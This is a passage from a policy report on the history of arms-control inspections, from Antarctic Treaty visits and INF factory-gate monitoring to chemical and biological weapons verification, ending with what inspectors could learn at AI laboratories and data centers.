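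Owen's legal argument was reasonable, because Article VII's list of what observers may inspect does not mention documents. On this reading, an observer could enter every cabin on the *Arneb* but would have no right to open a folder. That would have made "complete freedom of access" narrower than it sounds and closer to managed access. But managed access rests on rules both sides have agreed, whereas Owen was proposing an American reading of rules already in force. The Soviet Union could have adopted the same reading for its own ships and stations.

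A rule against reading files would hardly have hindered inspectors in Antarctica, because most of the military activities that the treaty forbids leave large physical traces. An observer can notice an airfield with bombers on it without reading any files. The same rule would ruin the inspection of an activity whose main traces are in records.

The episode supports the idea that governments could open Antarctica because inspection there put few secrets at risk, but it changes the explanation for the low risk. Navy ships brought secrets with them, so the continent's remoteness did not protect those secrets. The Navy limited the risk by leaving its sensitive code equipment elsewhere, and Owen wanted to do much the same with paper. This worked because a supply ship can do its job without most of those secrets. Governments cannot clear the secrets in this way from a site that exists to produce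 or use them, such as a weapons laboratory, before the inspectors arrive.

The dates also suggest that nobody had worked through the problem before signing. In 1959 the United States demanded inspection of everything in Antarctica, but in late 1961 it was still deciding what foreigners could read on its ships. Officials had probably assumed that little was at stake, as we would expect if states accepted inspection because they had little to hide.

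### The first inspections

CSIS reports that New Zealand made the first inspection in 1963, when its observers visited two American stations, McMurdo and the South Pole. So the United States accepted observers from a friendly country before sending its own to Soviet stations.

The United States announced its plan to inspect in September 1963. According to The Press (1963), a Christchurch newspaper, the Soviet Union "agreed reluctantly" on 28 September. The United States did not legally need this agreement, because the treaty gave the Soviet Union no right to refuse. A government with nothing to hide at a research station may still dislike being seen to admit American inspectors, especially while it is resisting inspections at home.

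The visits took place in January 1964. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on them describes two groups of three observers. One went to Argentine, Chilean and British stations, and the other, with an interpreter, went to French, New Zealand and Soviet ones. Five of the six countries were American allies, so Moscow could not easily complain that the Americans had singled it out.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the observers to remember that every country active in Antarctica had been friendly and cooperative toward the United States there, and that American policy was to keep it that way. CSIS, which quotes these instructions, adds that Washington presented the inspections as neither hostile nor a sign of any particular suspicion. The observers submitted their report in May, and the government published it instead of classifying it.

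The journey to the Soviet station at Vostok shows how closely inspection and scientific work overlapped. Four observers flew there from McMurdo, 706 miles away, on an aircraft that was also carrying Navy construction workers and equipment. Papers Past's *U.S. Observers Visit Mirny* reported that the Americans were going to build a 130-foot antenna at Vostok for a joint study of cosmic rays. The observers' own navy was therefore putting up a structure that might otherwise have worried them at a rival's remote base. The same month, the commander of the Navy's Antarctic support force and the director of the American research program spent three hours with the leader of the Soviet expedition at Mirny, the main Soviet base, according to Papers Past's *American Antarctic Leaders Visit Russian Base*.

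Scientists and support crews therefore saw much of each other's stations without invoking Article VII. The article added a formal right to inspect areas that a host might not have shown visitors.

The United States nevertheless chose observers who could recognize military equipment. Papers Past's *New U.S. Observers For Antarctica* reported that the nine who replaced the previous observers in December 1966 included a specialist in space observation and in missile and rocket design. The others included two members of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a parasitologist and an expert on the conservation of birds and mammals. According to the 1958 intelligence estimate, the Soviet Union planned to fire high-altitude research rockets in Antarctica. Only someone with relevant training could judge whether such a rocket also served a military purpose.

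### Why the Moon and the seabed got less

In the test-ban talks of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year on its own territory, though it had accepted an unlimited number in Antarctica a few years earlier. This contrast is the best evidence that secrecy mattered, because Soviet territory held far more secrets. But Soviet territory, unlike Antarctica, also had an undisputed government that could keep foreigners out, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of secrecy from that of sovereignty.

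The Moon and the seabed help with this, because no state had recognized sovereignty over the Moon or the deep ocean floor.

| Place | Recognized owner | What observers might have seen | Inspection right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctica | None; seven states claim parts of it | Research stations, data of possible military value, some classified papers | Access at any time |
| Moon | None | Nothing at first; advanced spacecraft once someone built a base | Visits with notice, on a basis of reciprocity |
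| Seabed beyond twelve miles | None | Lawful military equipment | Observation; inspection mostly by agreement |
| Soviet territory, in the test-ban talks | Soviet Union | Military and industrial sites across the country | Moscow offered three inspections a year; no agreement |

The United States wanted the same unrestricted access on the Moon that it had obtained in Antarctica. Musto reports that the Soviet Union, citing safety, successfully argued for reciprocal visits arranged in advance. The Moon was emptier than Antarctica, so emptiness alone cannot have been enough to secure access at any time.

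The Soviet argument about safety had some merit. A surprise visitor at an Antarctic station needs food and a bed, while one at a lunar base might put everyone's air supply at risk. The argument would also have suited a government that wanted to protect its spacecraft. Rockets and spacecraft were closely related to long-range missiles, and the first lunar base would have contained some of its builder's most advanced equipment, whereas an Antarctic station needed huts, tractors, radios and scientific instruments. The Moon is therefore a counterexample to the claim that any empty place is easy to inspect, but it is consistent with the claim that inspection is easy where the inspected state expects to keep few secrets.

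The Soviet Union also had less to gain by conceding on inspection of the Moon in 1967 than it had in Antarctica in 1959. The United States would not sign an Antarctic treaty without effective inspection, and Moscow wanted to be included. According to a CIA review of Soviet policy, Moscow had formally protested in 1950 after the United States tried in 1948 to settle the question of Antarctic sovereignty without it. By accepting open inspection, the Soviet Union gained an equal position on the continent. No one yet had a base on the Moon, so Washington could accept a weaker inspection right there without losing access to any existing site.

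Musto reports that the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses of the seabed, as in Antarctica, while the United States succeeded in limiting the ban to nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. American negotiators argued that this narrower ban would be easier to enforce and would still deal with the greatest threat.

Undersea surveillance is probably also part of the reason the inspection right was weak, although Musto's account does not establish this. By then the United States had laid lines of microphones on the ocean floor to listen for Soviet submarines. A complete military ban could have made them illegal, and inspection at any time could have shown the Soviet Union where they were and how well they worked. The Americans did not mention the microphones when they explained their position in the negotiations, but doing so would have drawn attention to a secret system.

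The Antarctic Treaty bans nearly all military activity, which leaves few lawful military secrets for inspectors to discover and makes its wide right of inspection easier for states to accept. The Seabed Treaty bans only the most destructive weapons, so a state may keep other military equipment on the ocean floor and has good reason to keep inspectors away from it. In this respect, an agreement that bans more may be easier to inspect.

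### Other explanations

Fear of Soviet deployment explains why the United States demanded inspection, but not why the Soviet Union agreed, since a state that wanted to deploy weapons would have had strong reason to refuse. Nor does it explain why the United States accepted Soviet observers at its own stations, unless American officials thought the observers would do little harm.

Musto observes that the Antarctic Treaty preserved the demilitarized state of a continent that was already demilitarized. No government had to dismantle a base or give up a weapon, and a single missile would have been conspicuous among the research huts. The lack of weapons overlaps with the lack of secrets but is distinct from it, since a place can have no weapons but many secret industrial designs, or a few old guns that everyone knows about. In Antarctica, the lack of weapons made the ban easy to accept and violations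 fairly easy to recognize, while the lack of secrets made it easy to let a rival inspect.

Disputed sovereignty also helped make inspection acceptable. The Soviet Union recognized none of the territorial claims, and in 1958 all its stations stood in the sector Australia claimed, so it benefited from a right to go anywhere without asking Australia. But nobody owned the Moon or the deep seabed either, and inspection there is weaker, so the lack of a recognized owner cannot alone explain why Antarctica was so open to inspection.

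Scientific cooperation made visits normal. Countries had already set up stations and worked alongside one another during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research program. Cooperation also reduced the number of secrets. In 1958, the thing of most military interest that American analysts could identify at Soviet stations was scientific data, which the treaty later called on governments to make public. Because cooperation was one reason states had little to hide, it is hard to treat it as a separate, competing explanation for why they accepted inspection.

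The Arctic is also icy and remote, but it includes Russian and American territory, and both countries' nuclear submarines have patrolled it for decades. Musto thinks Antarctic arms control would be difficult to apply there. He also notes that Latin American diplomats, who made their own densely populated region free of nuclear weapons in 1967, dismissed Antarctica as an area "of eternal snow". They thought Antarctica had been an easy case, though more because it lacked people than because there was little to hide.

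The record suggests that having little to hide partly explains why states accepted Antarctic inspection. Judging by its resistance to inspection at home, the Soviet Union would probably not have accepted anytime access if its Antarctic stations had held many secrets. But the inspection right also depended on the United States insisting on it and the Soviet Union wanting the treaty. Governments limited what inspection could expose by banning military activity in the treaty and, in the American case, by leaving code equipment off the ships.

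### Dual-use equipment at today's stations

Dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, was a problem before the treaty. American analysts mentioned the monitoring of military satellites in 1958, and modern stations can do much more of this monitoring. CSIS reports concern about how Chinese stations might use dual-use technology. The U.S. Coast Guard Academy (2025) lists technological advances and the intrusion of geopolitics among the developments now straining the Antarctic system.

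Inspectors can easily find a satellite dish, note its size and direction, ask the staff what it does, and compare the answer with the station's published research. But they cannot tell by looking at the dish who receives the data. A station that mostly downloads weather observations may also pass a useful measurement to a navy. To rule this out, inspectors would have to examine software, logs and communications, and possibly trace the data to computers in the country that runs the station, where the Antarctic Treaty gives them no right of entry.

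This changes the balance that made inspection acceptable in 1959. The visible equipment reveals less about whether the host is complying, and the records that would reveal more are more sensitive. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a treaty policing every military use of data would need much more openness, and each step would carry more risk for the host. Governments have so far avoided the problem by inspecting stations without demanding that much access.

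The Australian Antarctic Program's *Treaty inspections* says inspection is as much about protecting the environment as about ensuring peaceful use, following the environmental protocol that the parties adopted in 1991. A team that comes mainly to check fuel tanks and waste disposal is poorly placed to assess a signals receiver. CSIS counts only two American inspections from 2013 to early 2024, one of which included national security officials.

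Political relations among the parties have also worsened. The Lowy Institute reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine led to condemnations and walkouts at the treaty meetings of 2022 and 2023, which it calls unprecedented in Antarctic diplomacy. Governments that distrust each other are less likely to accept a scientist's word about what a dish is for.

None of this has stopped inspections, and the American visits of January 2026 included Chinese and Russian stations. A host still risks little by admitting observers, because seeing an antenna does not reveal the data that passes through it. For the same reason, observers can describe the antenna accurately and still not know whether a military uses it. If they asked to see the station's records, the host could reply, as the Navy wanted to in 1961, that the right to inspect a place does not include a right to read what is kept there.

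## How have inspectors been admitted to sites that hold military or commercial secrets?

Governments have negotiated inspections of missile factories and chemical plants, even though secrets cannot be removed from these sites as they could from the American supply ships in Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of missile factories in 1987, and most of the world's governments have accepted inspections of chemical plants under a treaty that opened for signature in 1993. An attempt to arrange similar inspections of biological facilities failed in 2001.

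### The inspections Washington proposed and then refused

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 required both superpowers to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. NATO worried most about the Soviet SS-20, which travelled on a mobile launcher. Satellites could count fixed silos, but a crew could move a launcher at night and hide it, so the United States wanted inspectors on the ground. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, it proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused the proposal, which, as Coe and Vaynman recount, would have opened almost any missile-related site in either country.

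In March 1987, U.S. negotiators were still calling for inspections and a permanent presence at key installations, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. One plan under consideration would have stationed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country and allowed inspections of suspect sites at two hours' notice, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reported.

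Soviet policy had changed by April 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev proposed highly intrusive verification to the American secretary of state. His chief INF negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, pointed out that the Americans wanted inspectors only at the gates of missile factories, whereas the Soviets would let them inside. Coe and Vaynman suspect that some of these offers were bluffs, but they cite papers from a senior Soviet arms adviser that show officials seriously considered inspection.

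American agencies now had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own sites. Officials nicknamed the American plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into places as irrelevant as a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether.

The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reports that in August 1987 President Reagan approved dropping the U.S. demand for continuous inspection of Soviet missile plants and sharply limiting short-notice visits to suspect sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Department of Energy wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from intelligence equipment and nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany objected to inspections near their own sensitive bases. Officials also gave a less important reason.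 Moscow had agreed in July to give up the missiles under negotiation worldwide, not only in Europe, so it would have to destroy the workshops that a hidden force would need.

Some American officials may never have wanted the Soviet Union to accept the inspections they proposed. A former diplomat claims in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that substantial groups within the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for deliberately unrealistic inspections. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe at home, confident that Moscow would refuse. This helps explain the timing of the retreat. As long as the Soviet Union refused, Washington could demand any amount of access without working out what it would lose from inspections at home.

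Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, defended the weaker terms in a speech a week after the treaty was signed. The text is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. He said that only anytime, anywhere inspection with no right of refusal would offer any hope of ruling this out, and that giving Soviet inspectors the same access was not in American interests. But he argued that a hidden missile would be of little military use, because the Soviet Union could not test it, train troops to fire it or maintain bases for it without the United States noticing.

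His argument requires verification to detect only violations that matter militarily, rather than any violation. That was reasonable for the SS-20 because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear warheads, so a few extra missiles would have changed little. The argument would be weak for an agreement that a single hidden object could defeat.

### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The Soviet Union intended to keep making a long-range missile, the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. It assembled the SS-25 at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, in the same plant where it had assembled the SS-20. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. An American at the gate could not tell whether a canister held a permitted SS-25 or a banned SS-20.

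The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how the INF Treaty let each side monitor one of the other's plants without entering it. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside the plant, day and night, for up to 13 years. American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for an American missile banned by the treaty. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check vehicles as they left. At Magna, they examined vehicles carrying missile stages and other cargo above an agreed size, 3.68 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter.

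At Votkinsk the Americans weighed and measured any railcar large and heavy enough to carry an SS-20. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister, have the cap removed and look at the missile inside. For the other canisters they were to rely on CargoScan, a large machine that could X-ray a railcar with its canister closed. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 meters long in the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long in the SS-25, so an image of a small part of the missile was enough to tell them apart.

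Coe and Vaynman credit the United States with this solution. The Pentagon had asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates in late 1983, and Sandia built a full-scale demonstration site. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet negotiators proposed giving inspectors the right to use imaging devices. Both accounts can be true, since the Americans developed the technology and the Soviets may have preferred a scanner at the gate to inspectors opening every canister.

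When the Americans declared the scanner ready in late February 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its images on magnetic tape. Lifflander (2015), an inspector at the plant, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that they also still worried about what design details the X-ray might reveal. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant, and the plant's officials refused to let the Americans scan it. The railcar stood in a building in the American compound for more than a week while the two governments argued. The factory faced fines from the Soviet Defense Ministry for late delivery, and its managers asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay them.

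On 9 March the officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The Americans asked them to open the canister, shone flashlights along the missile and counted three stages. Two more railcars left unscanned that day, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Secretary of State James Baker protested. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that his protest was believed to be the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on new procedures, and the scanner was in use by the end of March.

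The dispute shows why it helps to have a second way of checking. Soviet officials refused a scan but let the Americans look at the outside of the missile, which settled the question for that railcar. The dispute also shows that a host may keep objecting to an instrument after accepting it in a treaty. More than two years passed between the signing of the treaty and the first routine scans.

### Instruments that limit what inspectors learn

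Inspectors faced a similar problem at former SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union had converted for the SS-25. A canister on a launcher there might contain an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one, and warheads give off neutrons that pass through a canister wall. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure:

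1. In the summer of 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them.
2. At later inspections the team measured only the outside of each canister while the hosts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the two sides treated the missile as a permitted one.
4. If it differed by more, the host had to open the canister.
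5. Whatever the readings, the team could choose one canister at random and have it opened.

The 50 percent margin was acceptable because the detector only had to distinguish one warhead from three. A more precise instrument might have revealed something about the warhead's design to the Americans.

The two governments also controlled the inspectors' instruments. Under the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, the host could examine the equipment when the inspectors arrived. If the host found that an item could do more than the treaty required, the team leader could argue for it. If the host still objected, the item went back to the aircraft or into locked storage, and both sides sent written statements to their governments.

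These methods were early steps toward the information barrier, a device that measures something secret and reports only whether it meets an agreed test. In a full information barrier, the X-ray image or neutron reading never leaves a sealed box, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light. CargoScan fell short of this because American inspectors looked at its images. Coe and Vaynman overstate its protection when they write that the sensor would reveal nothing else about permitted missiles, since they also report a later Soviet accusation that the images covered several centimeters more than the two sides had agreed.

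A full information barrier protects the host better but is harder for the inspector to trust. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the light to turn green, and cannot check the result against the raw data, which the box conceals. The host also worries, in its case that the box contains a hidden recorder. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such devices for inspecting plutonium from nuclear weapons, but never put them into service under an agreement.

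An information barrier also needs a simple test that separates what is allowed from what is forbidden. At Votkinsk, 20 centimeters of missile were enough to tell the two apart. Without such a test, engineers cannot specify what the barrier should measure.

### What the INF compromise could miss

The scanner covered only the plant at Votkinsk, so the inspectors there would not have seen an SS-20 assembled elsewhere or kept in a warehouse from before the treaty. For the total number of missiles, they depended on the Soviet declaration of about 650 SS-20s, and American intelligence analysts disagreed about whether to believe it. According to a February 1988 newspaper report that relies on unnamed sources and is in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech, the defense secretary asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his higher estimate.

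Other parts of the treaty reduced this risk. Inspectors counted the declared missiles, watched their destruction and made 20 short-notice visits a year to declared sites. Both countries used all of these visits in the first three years. The ban was also total, so a single SS-20 seen anywhere after the destruction deadline would have proved a violation. Nitze expected the next treaty, START, to need more inspection because it would limit the number of missiles instead of banning them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci told the Senate that START might require some form of anytime, anywhere inspection.

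### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, bans a whole class of weapons. Its inspectors have a harder task than the Americans at Votkinsk did, because tens of thousands of chemical plants around the world might be able to make a banned substance. The convention provides for routine inspections of declared sites. It also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of any site it suspects in another member state, declared or not.

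American officials had disagreed since 1984 over how much access chemical weapons inspectors should have. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to all military and government-owned facilities. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected that Moscow could then get into sensitive American sites unrelated to chemical weapons just by making a complaint. They argued that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept, according to documents that Coe and Vaynman cite. The Chemical Weapons Convention adopted managed access, under which the host must admit inspectors but may cover unrelated secrets.

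The rules are in Part X of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The annex has the same legal force as the convention's articles, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains. For an undeclared site, an inspection runs as follows:

1. **Request.** A government tells the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspectorate, which site it suspects, which rule it thinks the host has broken and what evidence it has. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours, but only by a three-quarters vote. The host cannot stop it.
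2. **Notice.** The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches an agreed point of entry, such as an airport. No member of the team may be a national of the accusing or the accused state, although the accuser may send an observer.
3. **Perimeter.** The host has 24 hours from the team's arrival to accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site or propose another, which must enclose all of the original. It must bring the team to a perimeter within 36 hours. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after that, the host's version stands.
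4. **Exits.** The host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Once at the perimeter, the inspectors watch the exits themselves, may inspect departing vehicles under managed access and may take air, soil and wipe samples. They may not search people or private passenger cars on their way out.
5. **Access.** The team and the host negotiate what the inspectors will see inside. Some access must begin within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
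6. **Inspection.** The team may stay for up to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more. It must start with the least intrusive methods it considers acceptable and must not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.
7. **Report.** The team reports what it found and how much access and cooperation it received. The host sees a draft first and may ask the OPCW to keep confidential information out of the version it circulates.

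With the minimum notice, the host of an undeclared site can therefore take up to 120 hours after learning the location to admit inspectors. At most declared sites, the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours and then receive a briefing of at most three hours, so with the same notice the maximum is 39 hours. A state that wanted to break the convention would probably do it at an undeclared site, where it would have the most time to clean up. Exit monitoring and sampling partly make up for the delay, because removing equipment in trucks would attract attention and chemical traces can remain on walls and in soil. But someone could still carry out a folder, a hard drive or a small flask.

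### What the host may cover

The convention obliges the host to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. The host may also take measures to protect national security, but may not use any of these grounds to conceal a violation. The annex names these permitted measures:

- removing sensitive papers from offices
- shrouding sensitive displays, stores and equipment, including computers and electronic systems
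- logging off computers and turning off instruments that display data
- restricting the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the convention's lists, or the products those chemicals break down into
- random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms and contents inside a sensitive building
- in exceptional cases, letting only individual inspectors into certain parts of the site

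A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in some other way. This duty distinguishes managed access from refusal. A host that covers a machine, for example, still has to show that the machine is not making a chemical weapon, and might do so by lifting part of the shroud. A host that keeps inspectors out of a room might let one look in from the doorway.

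Each protection reduces what inspectors can detect. Suppose a building has 100 rooms and inspectors may enter ten chosen at random. If one room contains forbidden work, they have a 10 percent chance of choosing it. If ten rooms do, they have a 67 percent chance of choosing at least one. Random selective access is therefore much more likely to catch a large program than one confined to a single laboratory. The host must still prepare every room, because it does not know which ones will be picked.

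The limit on samples works like an information barrier. The OPCW's portable instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so an inspector doesn't have to see the rest of a company's recipe. But a test restricted to the convention's lists might miss a nerve agent that a state had newly invented. Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the lists only in 2019, decades after Soviet chemists had developed them.

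### Practice inspections and a right nobody has used

Governments held trial inspections before they committed themselves to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The records of the Conference on Disarmament, where they negotiated the convention, include a Spanish report on a trial challenge inspection from June 1992. Britain rehearsed challenge inspections at some of its own sensitive military sites and concluded that managed access could protect unrelated secrets. Trials at chemical plants broadly supported the view that inspectors could check a plant's activities without exposing its commercial secrets, provided that both sides agreed in advance how to handle records and samples.

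These trials are better evidence that hosts can protect their secrets than that inspectors can catch violators. The hosts cooperated, and in most cases had nothing illegal to hide. A hostile government would use the same shrouds and delays more skillfully, to hide violations.

No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since 1997. The United States has accused another member of violating the convention but has not requested an inspection to settle the matter. Cuba's accusations about the American base at Guantanamo Bay also remain unresolved. Some officials fear that the right to request an inspection will stop deterring violations if nobody uses it.

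Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that governments do not use challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining the convention in 2013, fits this explanation because Russia protected it at the United Nations. But patronage cannot explain every unused opportunity, and the rules may also discourage accusers. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which can expose an intelligence source. Coe and Vaynman call this a "disclosure dilemma", since revealing evidence of cheating can make future cheating harder to detect. The accuser also risks public embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing after a five-day delay and with several rooms covered.

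Routine inspections, by contrast, are common. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention says that inspectors may ask questions, examine records and move freely around a plant within the limits of their mandate. Companies can prepare for these inspections because the inspectors come to check a declaration, and their visit does not imply an accusation.

### Managed access at nuclear sites

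The IAEA uses a similar compromise. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed that Iraq had run a secret nuclear program alongside its declared facilities, the agency drew up a model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two. The state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a bomb, but these arrangements must not prevent the agency from giving credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present. Inspectors can do a good deal within these limits because nuclear work leaves traces. A cloth wiped across a surface may pick up particles of enriched uranium even if a cover hides the machine that enriched it.

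### The protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons program. According to a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman quote, the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after this program came to light, mainly to protect its own work on biological defense. American concern for government secrets therefore came before the better-known dispute over company secrets.

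Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. The 2001 draft would have required governments to declare certain facilities, such as biodefense laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organization would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

PhRMA, the trade association of the large American drug companies, opposed routine visits but was more willing to accept an investigation where there was specific evidence of a violation. Its members feared for their production methods and their reputations, since the public might take a visit by weapons inspectors as a sign of guilt. They also worried about sampling, because a company may spend years developing a microbial strain that produces a drug efficiently, and a competitor could grow that strain from living cells on a swab. Sampling could therefore give away more than it would at a chemical plant, where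 a sample may show only what the plant makes.

Several governments tested managed access in the 1990s with trial visits to vaccine and pharmaceutical plants. Britain, among others, reported that it had protected commercial secrets while letting visitors understand the work done at a site. As in the chemical trials, the companies had volunteered and the visitors were not looking for ways to steal from them.

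On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said the draft would endanger national security and confidential business information without improving the ability to verify compliance.

The draft's defenders replied that the host would have controlled access during routine visits and could have refused to give samples. They added that drug companies already admit government health inspectors, who see production records in detail. These are good answers to the fear of industrial espionage, though a health inspector normally works for a government that the company has reason to trust, and an international team might include a rival's nationals. But the host's control over access strengthened Mahley's other objection, because a government with a weapons program could keep visitors away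 from it.

The defenders valued the visits more for the questions they could raise than for the chance of catching violators in the act. A team might notice that a plant had more fermentation tanks than its declared products required, and other governments could then ask for an explanation or an investigation. The US government judged this benefit too small to justify the risk.

The negotiations never recovered, and in 2026 the convention still has no inspectors. In December 2022 its members set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification, and asked it to finish before their next review conference, due by 2027. By the end of 2025 the group had not agreed on a system. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but an announcement of this kind does not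 settle who would collect the data or from which sites.

### Why chemical firms said yes

American chemical companies had also worried about industrial espionage, and lawyers asked whether international inspections of private plants would violate the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. Yet the industry's main trade association helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to ratify it. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms would have lost export sales if the United States had stayed out. The firms also wanted to avoid being associated with poison gas. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the United States stayed out of the biological protocol.

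The two industries also differed in what inspectors needed to establish. Chemical inspectors have lists of substances to look for, and a company can prove that a substance is absent without explaining everything else in its tanks. Biological inspectors would have had to judge purpose, because the same organism and the same fermenter may serve to make a vaccine or a weapon. Even small amounts matter, because a few living cells can grow into a large stock, and a plant can remove evidence by sterilizing its equipment between batches. Inspectors would therefore have needed to see more of a drug company's secrets than of a chemical company's, and would still have been less certain of the result. This makes the trade-off between transparency and security harder in biology, because deterrence requires more openness and each step of openness does more damage.

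The successful agreements each limited detection in a different way. The INF Treaty did not allow inspectors to search for hidden missiles outside declared sites, and relied instead on satellites and the difficulty of keeping a missile force usable in secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a search almost anywhere, but inspectors can be delayed and may not see everything inside the site. The United States limited detection further in 1998, when it passed a law to carry out the convention. That law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not permit, and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If other governments copied these exceptions, inspectors could wait five days at a site's perimeter and then be refused entry.

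## What could an inspector learn at an AI laboratory or data center?

An AI chip looks the same whether it is training a prohibited model or answering a customer's question, so an inspector could walk through a data center during a training run without learning what the chips were computing. Inspectors at Votkinsk faced the same problem with sealed missile canisters. In both cases, the danger to the host begins when inspectors ask to see what a canister holds or what a chip is computing.

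*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) singles out models, data and code as the information that a verification system must protect from theft. A host also has to keep secret its customers' files, the design of the site and where a saboteur could do the most damage.

### Two kinds of site

An AI laboratory is mostly offices, where researchers design models, write the code that trains them and discuss which experiments worked. Its secrets are in people's heads, in internal documents and on whiteboards. It may have no large collection of AI chips.

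A data center houses the chips, but few people there understand what the chips are doing. Its technicians replace failed parts and keep the cooling running, while researchers send it work over a network from hundreds of miles away. Training produces a model's weights at the data center, and they stay in its storage. When the developer offers the model to users, it copies the weights onto more chips, often at several sites.

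An inspector who only wants to know how many chips a site has can therefore stay away from the researchers. One who wants to know why a company ran a particular experiment would get little from the technicians. If the host covered nothing and switched nothing off, the different kinds of inspection would expose roughly the following:

| Secret | Main location | Walk-through | Staff interview | Document check | Network connection |
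|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Data center | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training code | Laboratory, with copies at the data center | Only a glimpse on a screen | In outline | Yes | Yes |
| Algorithmic secrets | Laboratory | Perhaps, on a whiteboard | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the code |
| Training data | Data center, with lists at the laboratory | No | Sources and methods | Sources and amounts | Yes |
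| Customers' data | Data center | No, though labels may show who the customers are | Little | Contracts and usage records | Yes |
| Chip and network layout | Data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Weak points for sabotage | Data center | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through control systems |

Of the four, a walk-through reveals the least about most of these secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version that governments could start at once: inspectors visit a data center, count its chips and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They would see which chips the host owns and how it has wired them together. They would also see the transformers that bring in the power, the pumps that move the cooling water and the points where the network cables enter the building. Satellite images and building permits already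 show some of this, but they rarely show which single failure would stop the whole site. A military planner would like to know that, so Coe and Vaynman's warning about inspectors who note targets for an air strike applies here with little change.

Interviews are riskier at the laboratory. Baker and colleagues suggest that interviews could expose violations when staff contradict one another. But if an inspector asks why a training run used half as many chips as the one before, the true answer may be that the company has found a better way to train models. The researcher would then have to disclose an algorithmic secret or appear to be hiding a violation by declining to answer.

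Documents have a similar problem. A record of every job a data center has run would help an inspector add up the computing it has used. It would also show a rival which experiments the company abandoned, so the rival could skip them.

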